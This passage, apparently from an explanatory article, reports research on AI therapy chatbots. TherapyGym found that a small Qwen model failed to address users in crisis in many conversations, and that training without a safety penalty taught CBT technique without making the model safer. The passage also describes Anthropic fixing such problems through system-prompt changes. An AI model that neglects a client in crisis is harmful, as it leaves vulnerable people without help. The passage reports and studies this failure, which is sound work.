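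In TherapyGym, human raters found that a smaller model, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, failed to address a crisis in half of its conversations before training. Training on both skill and safety cut that to 20%. When Huang and colleagues trained the model without the penalty for safety failures, its average failure rate was 43% according to their judge, no better than the 38% before training. The model had learned CBT without becoming safer. This is good evidence for the idea behind the Brown study, that a model can improve its clinical technique without improving its ethical conduct.

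Anthropic's results also give some evidence on whether prompting helps, which the Brown study couldn't test because it had no unprompted model for comparison. The company largely dealt with the problems in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. So a system prompt can make a model safer with clients in crisis, at least when the developer writes it and measures the result. But that prompt only protects people who use claude.ai, and a company that builds a therapy app on the same model has to write its own, as the seven peer counselors did.
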